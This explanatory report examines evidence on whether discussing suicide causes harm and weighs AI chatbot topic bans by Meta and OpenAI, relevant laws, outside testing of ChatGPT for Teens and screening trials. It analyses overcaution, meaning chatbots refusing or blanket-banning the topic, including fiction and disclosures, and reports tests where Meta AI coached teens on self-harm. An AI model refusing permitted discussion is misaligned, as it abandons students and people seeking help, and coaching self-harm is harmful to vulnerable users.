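# Does Discussing Suicide Cause Harm? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Topic Restrictions

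## What does it mean to restrict a topic, and why has suicide been treated as dangerous to discuss?

Companies that run AI chatbots decide in advance what their systems may talk about. Many of their rules restrict particular outputs, but some prohibit an entire subject, such as suicide. The worry behind such a rule is that talking about suicide can itself cause someone to start considering it, or make a person who is already suicidal worse.

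*Ethical concerns in suicide research* (Barnard, Dempster and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of suicides worldwide at about 800,000 a year, so wrongly allowing or restricting discussion of suicide could do serious harm. If talking about it is dangerous, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could harm many people by allowing it. But banning the topic when discussion is safe would protect no one and would turn people away when they have finally told someone.

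### Restricting a topic and restricting content

A topic restriction is a rule that prevents an AI system from discussing a subject at all, whatever the user's purpose. For example, a fifteen-year-old might ask a homework assistant why *Romeo and Juliet* ends the way it does. If the assistant's makers had restricted the topic of suicide, it would reply that it cannot discuss this and offer a helpline number.

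A content restriction is narrower. It forbids particular outputs, such as encouragement or information about suicide methods, but allows discussion of the subject. Under such a rule, the same assistant would explain the play and help the student work out what to say to a friend who had sent a frightening message. It would still decline to tell anyone how to end a life.

OpenAI describes roughly this kind of content restriction for ChatGPT. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, the company trains the system to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show local crisis resources to the user who asked. A rule's label does not always make clear whether it restricts a whole topic or only certain content. Fortune (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT for Teens would have "content restrictions around things like suicide, self-harm", which could mean either.

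The argument for the wider rule is that a chatbot cannot verify who is asking. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites an essay by a writer who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by disguising his purpose. Under a rule without exceptions, such a person would gain nothing by disguising their purpose. But the rule would also leave students, worried friends, and people who openly say they are suicidal without an answer. Whether it is justified depends on how much harm discussing suicide does.

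### The basic terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself. Clinicians call it passive when it is a wish to be dead and active when it concerns ending one's life. Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019), in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, give "I'd be better off dead" as an example of passive ideation. The most severe active ideation includes a plan and the intent to act on it. Ideation comes and goes, sometimes within a few weeks, and some people live with passive ideation for years without ever making an attempt. Even among people at high risk, most survive. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, estimated that three or four in a hundred of them would die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz).

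Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It is different from suicidal behavior, but the two often occur in the same people, and companies tend to write one policy for both.

An iatrogenic effect is harm caused by assessment or care, such as an infection caught during surgery. Here the term refers to suicidal thoughts that begin or worsen because someone asked the person about suicide.

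It is hard to establish that someone became suicidal because they were asked about suicide. Suppose a doctor asks a patient about suicide on Monday and hears "no", then asks again on Friday and hears "yes". The first question may have caused the change, but suicidal thoughts fluctuate, and some patients develop them within a few days without being asked anything. To judge whether the question had an effect, the doctor needs to know how many patients do. The patient may also have had suicidal thoughts on Monday without disclosing them. Because asking uncovers existing thoughts, a clinic that starts asking about suicide will record more of them even if no patient has gotten worse.

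A disclosure is a user's statement that they have suicidal thoughts. "I don't want to be here anymore" may be a disclosure, while a question about suicide rates among farmers is, on its face, only a request for information. People decide whether to disclose based partly on what they expect to happen next. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many keep quiet to avoid involuntary hospitalization.

Redirection means pointing a user to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, either alongside a reply or in place of one. A refusal is a response that declines to engage with what the user said, so a message that gives only a crisis number is also a refusal, however kind its wording. (McBain and colleagues, whom the primer quotes, call this a "hard stop".) The distinction matters when reading company announcements, because "We direct users to help" can describe a chatbot that offers a number and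 continues the conversation or one that offers only the number.

### Five things that "discussing suicide" can mean

People who disagree about whether it is harmful to discuss suicide are often talking about different activities. There are at least five:

1. Asking someone whether they have suicidal thoughts, as a nurse does with a screening questionnaire.
2. Responding to a disclosure, as a friend, a therapist or a helpline volunteer does.
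3. Giving facts, for instance about warning signs, treatments or how common suicide is.
4. Depicting suicide in news or fiction.
5. Giving method information or encouragement.

Each has its own evidence. Asking is the easiest to test because researchers can randomly assign who is asked, and the trials that did so give little support to the fear that asking causes harm. Responding to a disclosure is harder to study. Every disclosure gets some response, even if it is silence, so researchers can only compare one response with another. Trials of asking don't test how to respond when someone says yes.

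Some evidence on teaching people facts about suicide comes from schools. Nugent and colleagues cite a review of ten years of prevention research, by Zalsman and colleagues, that found enough evidence to support school-based education programs, in which adults talk about suicide to classrooms of teenagers. News and fiction reach large audiences who did not ask for the subject, and nobody is watching how they react, so researchers have to look for changes across whole populations.

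Information about suicide methods is a separate issue. The strongest evidence in the same review was for making the means of suicide physically harder to get. Knowing about a method is not the same as having access to it, but if small obstacles save lives, there is good reason to be wary of removing one by providing this information.

It is a mistake to treat evidence about one of these activities as evidence about another. A reassuring trial of a screening question does not show that a chatbot's replies are safe over a three-hour conversation at night, nor does an alarming study of newspaper coverage show that a counselor should keep quiet. Lawsuits can lead to the same mistake. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, a news report of October 2025, mentions the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. They allege that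 ChatGPT gave him specific advice on how to kill himself. That allegation is about method information, but a company that responded by blocking the whole subject would also change how it treats disclosures and homework questions.

Chatbots make the five activities harder to separate in practice. A newspaper is used only to depict suicide and a screening form only to ask about it, but one chat can begin with talk about a novel, turn into a disclosure and end in a request for instructions. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. A developer who wants to treat the activities differently therefore has to notice when the user moves from one to another.

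### The belief that a question can plant the idea

The oldest objection to raising suicide with someone is that the question may put the idea in their head. This seems somewhat more plausible because of the separate worry that news of one suicide can lead to others. The objection can mean that the question gives the idea to someone who never had it, or that it stirs up thoughts or memories the person already has, and the two are easy to confuse.

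The clearest measure of how common the fear has been among professionals comes from research ethics committees, the bodies that must approve studies on human beings before they start. Lakeman and Fitzgerald (2009), in *The ethics of suicide research*, ran an online survey of committee members; there were 125 of them, Barnard and colleagues report, mostly in the United Kingdom and Canada. In that survey, according to Nugent and colleagues, 65% expressed concern that suicide research might worsen or reinforce the risk of suicide. (They date the survey to 2015, but the paper they cite for it is the one from 2009.)

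The figure is striking but needs careful interpretation, because the members were worried about people taking part in research, which can involve much more than one question. Part of their concern was that participants would have to revisit their experiences, which is more a fear of stirring up existing distress than of planting the idea of suicide. Saying that research "might" worsen risk is also weaker than believing that it does. Such committees also include people who aren't psychiatrists. Australia's rules, for example, require two lay members, a lawyer and someone who does pastoral care.

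Specialists had the same worry, though. Nugent and colleagues mention a survey of 28 suicide researchers, which found widespread concern that taking part in research might make people more suicidal.

In a 2015 letter to *Psychological Medicine*, D. Hubbeling argued that nobody can rule out the possibility that a participant will attempt suicide after being asked about it, and that ethics committees should assess studies with this in mind. The concern has some merit, because death is irreversible and a reassuring average can hide one person who reacted badly. But no amount of data could rule out a single case, so a committee that rejected studies for this reason could never approve one. The same reasoning applies to not asking, since nobody can rule out the possibility that someone died because no one asked. Committees need an estimate of how often each kind of harm occurs.

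Caution caused problems even for studies that went ahead. *Doing the Right Thing*, an article on the design of suicide prevention studies, lists delays, extra expense and changes to study design among the effects of ethics review, though most researchers thought the review had improved their work. *Challenges and Opportunities for Suicide Bereavement Research* reports that some boards restricted or raised concerns about studies of people bereaved by suicide without sound knowledge of whether the studies were safe.

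Attitudes seem to have relaxed since then. In 2019 Barnard and colleagues interviewed 15 chairs of Australian university ethics committees, or their delegates, and found a consensus that suicide as a topic was not in itself a reason to demand changes to a study. The interviewees still worried about distress, as much from an anonymous questionnaire as from a face-to-face interview. They wanted a competent research team and a protocol for responding to participants who turn out to be suicidal. They left the subject open and set conditions on how researchers handled it, which is much closer to a content restriction than to a topic restriction. But 15 people's accounts of their own committees cannot establish that the 65% has fallen, and 14 of the 44 committees the team wrote to never replied.

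Suicide prevention workers rely heavily on asking people about suicidal thoughts. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool, gives clinicians a structured way to assess how far those thoughts have gone. A program called QPR ("Question, Persuade, and Refer") trains members of the public to ask people directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, and then to steer them toward help. These practices don't prove that asking saves lives, and the Zalsman review found too little evidence for this kind of training to justify rolling it out on a large scale. But a chatbot that treats the question as too dangerous to ask departs from ordinary practice in the field.

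Nugent and colleagues go further and call the danger a "myth". They work at the US National Institute of Mental Health, study suicidal patients and argue for more such research, so they are not neutral.

### How many chatbot users raise the subject

The latest published estimate found is from October 2025, when OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Dawn calculated that the first percentage comes to about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

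The 0.15% includes only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. It leaves out those who only hint, and probably most of those with passive ideation, so the number of people a topic restriction would affect must be larger. But some of the 1.2 million may not be suicidal. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

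In a group of 100,000 users where 150 show real signs of planning or intent, suppose a detector catches all 150 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else (the 1% is invented for this example). It would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, and nearly seven in eight of its flags would be false alarms. If a company ended the conversation at every flag, it would cut off those 1,000 people as well as all 150 who had shown real signs.

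## What do AI companies and laws actually rule out?

The widest restrictions that large AI companies have announced apply to teenagers. In August 2025 Meta decided that its chatbots would no longer discuss suicide with teens. OpenAI announced a similar rule the next month but has since softened it. For adults, OpenAI forbids specific outputs and expects the chatbot to stay in the conversation. California requires companies to keep a protocol for users in crisis, though a cautious lawyer could read its law as requiring something stricter.

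### Meta's rule for teenagers

Meta told reporters in late August 2025 that it was training its AIs "not to engage with teens on" suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and to point them to expert resources instead. According to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*, the change would roll out over a few weeks to all teenage users of Meta AI in English-speaking countries.

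This is a topic restriction, because the AI redirects users instead of answering them. Meta mentioned no exception for purpose, so a girl who asked what to say to a suicidal friend would be referred to expert help just as if she were suicidal herself. Meta said it had previously designed its products to "respond safely" to prompts about the same subjects, which sounds more like a content restriction.

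The day before Engadget's report, the Washington Post covered a study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. In its tests, Meta AI coached teen accounts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta was also under pressure over a leaked policy document that permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors, and Senator Josh Hawley had told the company he planned to investigate.

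Meta called the new rule an "extra precaution" and cited no research on whether talking about suicide harms teenagers. But the test results gave Meta a different reason for the rule. Coaching falls under methods and encouragement, and Meta's existing safeguards had failed to prevent it, as a working content restriction would have. If a company cannot trust its chatbot with a subject, it is sensible to block the subject for a few weeks while engineers repair the product. A permanent rule needs a better argument, because after that time the company should have fixed the fault or explained why it can't.

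It is unclear which of these Meta intended. Its statement ended with the words "for now", which Engadget took to apply to all the new protections. But the words directly follow a separate measure that limited teens to a select group of AI characters, and BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide* described only that limit as temporary.

Andy Burrows, who heads the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, told the BBC that further safety measures were welcome but that Meta should have tested its chatbots before releasing them. He did not object to stopping the chatbots from discussing suicide.

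### OpenAI's rule for adults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers who build products on the models can switch it off. When the context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, the assistant should respond as supportively as it would if the person had said so openly.

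In the same document, OpenAI says that in mental health conversations the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings, help the person feel heard, and offer crisis resources where appropriate. It should "never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject, or if it says it isn't a therapist, suggests finding one and gives a hotline number. The responses Meta was training its chatbots to give teenagers are close to what OpenAI treats as an error.

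Developers may override the instruction to stay in the conversation, which ranks below the ban on encouraging self-harm. A company that builds a homework assistant on OpenAI's models can therefore stop it from discussing suicide, although the assistant should still tell a suicidal student that help exists, because that duty is part of the root-level rule. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those with "overly restrictive rules" will be less competitive. Competition seems a weak check here, because a school that buys a homework assistant is unlikely to learn how it treats a suicidal student until one writes to it.

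OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in the September post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT should not by default give adults instructions for suicide, but should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described sending the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Assigning more capable systems to these conversations suggests that the company did not want to end them.

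All of this describes intentions. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully match it.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

Altman's post, published weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI, contained a much stricter rule for users under 18. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them "even in a creative writing setting". ChatGPT would therefore refuse to help a seventeen-year-old write a short story about a brother's suicide, although it would help an eighteen-year-old with the same request.

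Altman also promised that if a user under 18 had suicidal ideation, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. He did not explain what ChatGPT would write back to the teenager. On a strict reading, the rule against discussion would let ChatGPT offer little more than a referral.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on December 18, introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. It also described safeguards under which ChatGPT should use "extra care when discussing" risky subjects with them, among them suicide and self-harm. This looks like a retreat from September's ban, since it assumes the model will discuss these topics, though OpenAI did not announce it as one. The company also wrote that the rest of the Model Spec still applied to teenagers. In October,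 the Model Spec had included the instruction never to quit the conversation.

The rules for fiction remained unclear. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI stressed that its limits for teenagers hold even when a user presents a request as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". That stops a teenager from getting instructions by calling them research for a novel, but whether the short story about the brother is acceptable still depends on what the limits forbid.

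OpenAI launched its current product for teenagers, ChatGPT for Teens, on August 18, 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised safeguards to "reduce exposure to content that may be harmful or developmentally inappropriate" while preserving teens' ability to "learn, create, and explore". The phrase "content restrictions around things like suicide" comes from AP's report on the launch, not from OpenAI's announcement. A pop-up tells new teenage users that ChatGPT "takes extra care with sensitive topics". None of this bans discussion of suicide. OpenAI now seems to restrict some content for teenagers, but an outsider cannot tell where the boundary is.

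Developers who want to copy OpenAI's approach to suicide and self-harm get little help from the company. In March 2026 it released ready-made safety policies for other firms that serve teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but not suicide or self-harm. In the same post, OpenAI warned that firms that struggle to write precise rules can end up with "overly broad filtering". A small firm without a policy to copy may well ban the subject of suicide entirely.

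Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has no separate rules for teenagers because it does not allow them as users. It was developing tools to detect users who are probably under 18 from cues in their conversations, according to Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction*, and would disable accounts that it confirmed belonged to minors. It already flagged chats in which users said they were under 18. This policy avoids the problem of what to tell a suicidal fifteen-year-old, but it also means closing the account of one who mentions her age while asking for help.

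The table sorts the Meta and OpenAI rules by the five kinds of discussion.

| | Meta, teens (August 2025) | OpenAI, adults (autumn 2025) | OpenAI, under 18 (September 2025) | OpenAI, under 18 (since December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about suicidal thoughts | Ruled out by implication | Not mentioned, but the model should explore what the user is experiencing | Ruled out by implication | Not mentioned |
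| Responding to a disclosure | Expert resources in place of a conversation | Stay in the conversation and offer crisis resources | Contact parents, or the authorities if harm is imminent | Extra care, and encouragement to seek support offline |
| Giving facts | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Apparently allowed, with extra care |
| Depicting suicide in fiction | Ruled out | Allowed on request | Ruled out | Unclear |
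| Methods or encouragement | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The companies agree about suicide methods and encouragement but differ over everything else. They offer the least guidance on asking people whether they are suicidal, the activity researchers have tested best. Their announcements don't make clear whether a chatbot may ask the direct question about suicide that QPR teaches members of the public to ask.

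### The reasons for caution

Both companies based their arguments on the vulnerability of young people. Altman wrote that AI is "a new and powerful technology" and that minors need significant protection from it. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for teenagers, encouraged AI developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". That could mean a shorter conversation or a more attentive one, and the association's statement, as OpenAI quoted it, does not address suicide.

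The failures in testing are a stronger argument for banning the subject. When Common Sense Media's testers got Meta AI to coach a teen account, they showed that a narrow rule can fail in practice. A content restriction requires the model to judge whether each message crosses a line. A ban on the subject requires a cruder judgment, which is easier to get right. Wrongly supplying instructions could also lead to someone's death, which is much worse than annoying a student by refusing to discuss *Hamlet*.

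Fiction makes the judgment harder, since a novelist and a person planning a suicide can send identical requests. A developer could allow the story but leave out any detail that would work as instructions, which fiction seldom needs. That would deal with most disguised requests for methods, but not with a long role-play in which a sympathetic character comes to see death as a relief, which can encourage a reader without any practical detail. Developers who worry about such scenes have some reason to keep teenagers away from them, but much less reason to refuse an essay on suicide in Shakespeare.

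These are respectable arguments, but none is evidence that discussing suicide harms teenagers, and neither company cited any such evidence. Altman wrote that OpenAI had decided "after talking with experts". OpenAI described its December principles as "grounded in developmental science". Its announcement of ChatGPT for Teens links to research on effective learning techniques to support the study features, but it bases the self-harm safeguards on "developmental science and guidance from experts" and names no study.

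OpenAI may have evidence that it has not published. It has a council of outside advisers on well-being and a network of physicians who help evaluate its models, and it can examine conversations that academics cannot see. But outsiders cannot assess evidence that stays inside the company. For example, they cannot tell why OpenAI moved from September's ban to December's "extra care". It may have learned that the ban did harm or was impractical, or it may just have chosen softer words.

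### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a person's social needs. Its central clause, as given in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, bars a company from letting such a chatbot engage with users unless the company has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notification referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and the company must publish the protocol's details.

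The company must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the report includes the number of crisis referrals and no personal information about users. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if the company gets better at noticing them, or if it starts sending the hotline to everyone who mentions something sad.

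The law's ban on "suicide content" is more sensibly read as covering content that promotes or assists suicide than as covering every mention of it. A company that took the broader meaning would block the subject, but the law also requires the chatbot to send a suicidal user the number of a suicide hotline, and that message is itself about suicide. Under the narrower reading, the chatbot must not promote or assist suicide and must refer users who disclose suicidal thoughts. A company could meet both duties while the chatbot continues to talk with the user, or it could have the chatbot give only a hotline number, since the clause does not require a conversation.

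The bill's history suggests that legislators did not think they were outlawing the subject of suicide. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* summarized an earlier version that required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm "expressed by a user", which was plainly a duty to respond. The final text focuses more on what the chatbot produces. But in July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) still summarized the existing law as requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation that users express. That summary includes a duty to respond, though it is unclear what platforms would remove other than users' own messages.

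New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses, including a referral to crisis services. It does not require AI companions to avoid discussing suicide.

California has since added a law specifically for children, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 10, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reported it as part of a group of measures on social media and chatbots. According to the legislature's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, the law deletes the duties that SB 243 placed on companies that know a user is a minor. The suicide protocol appears to remain in effect, because the digest describes it separately as a duty toward all users.

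OpenAI backed the bill, and in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, its policy chief, O'Leary (2026), listed the requirements it favored: companies must determine users' ages, assess risks before offering a product to young people, submit to independent audits, protect minors from harmful content "including self-harm", and connect them with crisis support when serious risks arise. This is a supporter's summary, and its wording on self-harm has the same ambiguity as the older law. Still, to connect young people with crisis support, a company has to notice when they are in crisis, which it cannot do if it ignores everything they write about suicide.

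The audits may matter more than the wording of the rules. Companies have so far written their own rules and mostly checked their own compliance, and some of the protections failed in the largest outside test of the past year.

### Whether age prediction and parental alerts work

Rules that apply only to teenagers depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI estimates this with a model that uses the account's age, the hours when someone is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the rules for under-18s and lets adults verify their age. Rules written for minors will therefore also restrict some adults.

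*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, 2026, by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports errors in the other direction. In its tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of use, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may be harder to classify than real ones, because a tester working through a list of prompts doesn't behave much like a child. But a stated age of 13 is about as strong a clue as the system could get. A teenager who lies about her birthday at sign-up may get the rules for adults indefinitely.

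The alerts to parents are also narrower than promised. In 2025, Altman said OpenAI would attempt to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal ideation. ChatGPT for Teens notifies parents only if they have linked their account to their child's, and only in "limited high-risk situations".

The institute's testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, and the testers concluded that the system probably responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count in its headline. Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), for NPR,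 states more broadly that the chatbot does not alert parents when teens talk about self-harm and suicide. These reports are consistent if the two alerts came from the older accounts.

Tech Times UK reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a failure rate, because not every prompt in a safety test should trigger an alert, and OpenAI had promised alerts only in limited situations. There is also a case for waiting before alerting parents. If the system sent an alert at every dark remark, most would be false alarms, and a false alarm can start a frightening confrontation at home. Some teenagers also have good reasons not to want their parents to know.

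But this defense does not cover the new accounts. An explicit statement of suicidal thoughts is the clearest warning a chatbot can get, and a teenager may make one only once, or in the first week of using the product. A parent who has linked the accounts would expect to hear about it. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media makes a similar complaint, that parents who trust the publicity will believe the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble".

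After the teenage version launched, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute judged warranted across the mental health conditions it tested. The institute had run the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts in July and early August, before the launch, and some protections performed worse afterward. This suggests the new settings may have weakened those protections, but OpenAI may also have changed other things about ChatGPT in the same weeks. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them something safer.

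The institute takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, and Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on its developer policies that spring. Neither connection seems to have made the verdict more lenient.

One protection that did work was ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play. OpenAI can evidently train a model to refuse a whole category of request, and it could probably enforce a ban on discussing suicide the same way. But such a ban would not have produced the missing alerts, and it would have provided the missing referrals only if the refusals included a crisis number.

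## What happened when people were randomly assigned to be asked about suicide?

The evidence that Meta and OpenAI did not cite includes randomized trials of asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts. In four of these trials, researchers gave one group a single set of questions about suicide and another group something else. Three of the trials found no sign of harm from the questions. In the fourth, students who got the questions ended up in a slightly worse mood than those who didn't.

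### Why chance has to decide who gets the question

Doctors don't choose at random which patients to ask about suicide. They ask the ones who seem depressed, have attempted suicide before or have said something worrying. Those patients are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts later, whether or not anyone asks.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and its doctors ask the 100 who look worst about suicide. Two weeks later, 20 of those 100 have suicidal thoughts, compared with 18 of the other 900. The rate is ten times as high among the patients the doctors asked, but it could be that high even if asking had no effect. Researchers can try to correct for how the doctors chose whom to ask by comparing patients with similar depression scores, but doctors also react to things the scores don't record, such as a patient's tone of voice.

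Randomized trials assign people by chance to be asked about suicide or not. If the groups are large enough, each will contain about the same share of people who would have become suicidal anyway. A difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must then come from the question.

Asking also uncovers thoughts people already had, and randomization does not remove this difficulty. To find out how many people in the comparison group are suicidal, researchers have to ask them too. The trials that measured suicidal thoughts therefore asked one group at the start, waited, and then asked everyone, so in effect they compared asking early with asking late. The wait was two days in one trial and about two weeks in another. After that, everyone had been asked, so neither trial could detect an effect that took months to appear.

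### Two days in New York high schools

The largest trial is also the most relevant to the worry about teenagers. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, studied 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomized whole classes so that students with different forms did not sit side by side. In the first survey, 1,172 students answered mental health questions that included some about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, while the other 1,170 filled in the same survey without those questions. Two days later, both groups took a second survey that asked everyone about suicidal thoughts.

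In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had already answered the suicide questions reported having suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others. If the questions had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about half the time (P = 0.49). On a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, scored from 0 to 90, the groups averaged 6.5 and 6.6, according to Psychiatric News, a newspaper for psychiatrists.

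The researchers also measured distress, on a mood scale running from -12 to 60. At the end of the first survey, the average was 5.5 for students who had just answered the suicide questions and 5.1 for the rest. Two days later, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9. Among students who got the suicide questions, 13.3% said they had felt depressed, compared with 11.0% of those who didn't get them. Most of these differences point toward slightly more distress among the students who were asked about suicide, but none is large enough to distinguish from chance.

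The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts, which is the odds among students who got the questions divided by the odds in the control group, was 1.2, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) was 0.72 to 2.00. If 3.9% of students would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, that range corresponds to between 2.8% and 7.5% of the students who got the questions. The trial would almost certainly have shown an effect if the questions had caused suicidal thoughts in one student in ten, but it could have missed an effect on one in a hundred.

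Because people usually worry most about asking those who are already vulnerable, Gould and colleagues looked separately at students with symptoms of depression, substance use problems or a past suicide attempt. The suicide questions did not seem to make things worse in any of these groups. Depressed students who got the questions were less distressed than those who didn't (P = 0.01), and students with a past attempt who got them were less suicidal than those who didn't (P = 0.02). Psychiatric News reported that among the 544 students with raised depression scores, 18.9% of those who got the questions expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who didn't.

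Gould told the newspaper that it "may have been a relief to be asked". That is plausible, since many suicidal teenagers have told no one. But the researchers compared several subgroups on several outcomes, and that many comparisons can produce a few low P values by chance. With 544 students, the gap between 18.9% and 23.8% could also be chance. *School Suicide Screening Does Not Promote Suicidal Thoughts* (Wellbery, 2005), a summary for family doctors, describes the depressed students in the two groups as no different, which fits the figures for suicidal thoughts but not the one for distress. The subgroup results are good evidence against a large harm to vulnerable students, but weak evidence of a benefit.

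*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014), a later review, overstates the benefit. It reports that students who got the questions had significantly lower distress (P = 0.01), but that result comes from the depressed students alone. Across all students, distress was very slightly higher in the group that got the questions.

The survey was also part of a program that provided considerable support, which *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe* (Labouliere, Kleinman and Gould, 2015) describes using the same data. Parents received two letters about the program and the content of the questionnaires, and could opt their children out. A psychologist, psychiatrist or social worker evaluated the 317 students identified as at risk, and social workers called their parents to explain the results and discuss treatment. The trial is therefore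 stronger evidence for asking teenagers about suicide when adults are ready to act on the answers than for giving them a questionnaire whose answers nobody reads.

The letters may also have blurred the comparison. Some students in the comparison group probably knew from their parents that the survey program was about suicide, even though their first form didn't mention it. Labouliere and colleagues had data from both days for only 2,145 of the 2,342 students, so about 8% were missing. If the questions had upset some students so much that they stayed home, the second survey would have missed them. The mood scores make that less likely, because the researchers collected the first set before anyone could stay home, and the groups hardly differed.

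### Two weeks in London doctors' practices

Dazzi and colleagues cite a survey of 170 German primary care doctors in which 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients because they worried that doing so might encourage suicidal thoughts.

*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (Crawford and colleagues, 2011) tested that fear on adults. The researchers recruited 443 patients at four practices in north and west London who had all said yes to at least one of two questions about low mood and loss of interest. They told the patients only that the study was about how people respond to screening for "health and emotional problems". In a telephone interview, one group answered six questions about suicide, such as whether they had felt in the past two weeks that life was not worth living and whether they had thought of taking their life. The other group answered six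 questions about health and lifestyle. Ten to fourteen days later, a second researcher, who did not know which group each patient was in, called everyone and asked the suicide questions.

The main outcome was feeling that life was not worth living. This symptom is mild but common among people at raised risk, so it could be an early sign that the questions had done harm. At the second interview, 28.0% of patients who had already answered the suicide questions reported the feeling, compared with 24.1% of those who had not (odds ratio 1.23, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.98).

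Among people who were asked about suicide, 23.2% reported wishing to be dead, compared with 22.9% of those who weren't asked. The shares reporting thoughts of taking their own lives were 14.7% and 11.3%, respectively (odds ratio 1.36, confidence interval 0.72 to 2.54). As in New York, the differences lean slightly toward harm but could easily be due to chance.

In their summary, Crawford and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.88 for the main outcome, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.18, after adjusting for patients' mental health, employment, medical practice and other factors. This points in the opposite direction from the unadjusted 1.23. They preferred the adjusted figure because asking the comparison group about suicidal thoughts at the start would have ruined the experiment, so they could not directly check that the groups started out similar. But the adjusted figure is hard to interpret.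 The model lets the effect of the questions differ between employed, unemployed and retired patients, so 0.88 describes only the unemployed, who were the baseline group. The unadjusted figure is a cleaner comparison of the two groups, and its wider interval better reflects the remaining uncertainty.

The trial also shows how much suicidal thoughts fluctuate. Of 129 patients who at first denied any thought of ending their life, five reported such thoughts two weeks later. Of the 37 who had such thoughts at the first interview, 17 no longer had them at the second. Without a comparison group, a doctor might conclude that the question caused the five new cases, but would be unlikely to conclude that it helped the 17 who improved.

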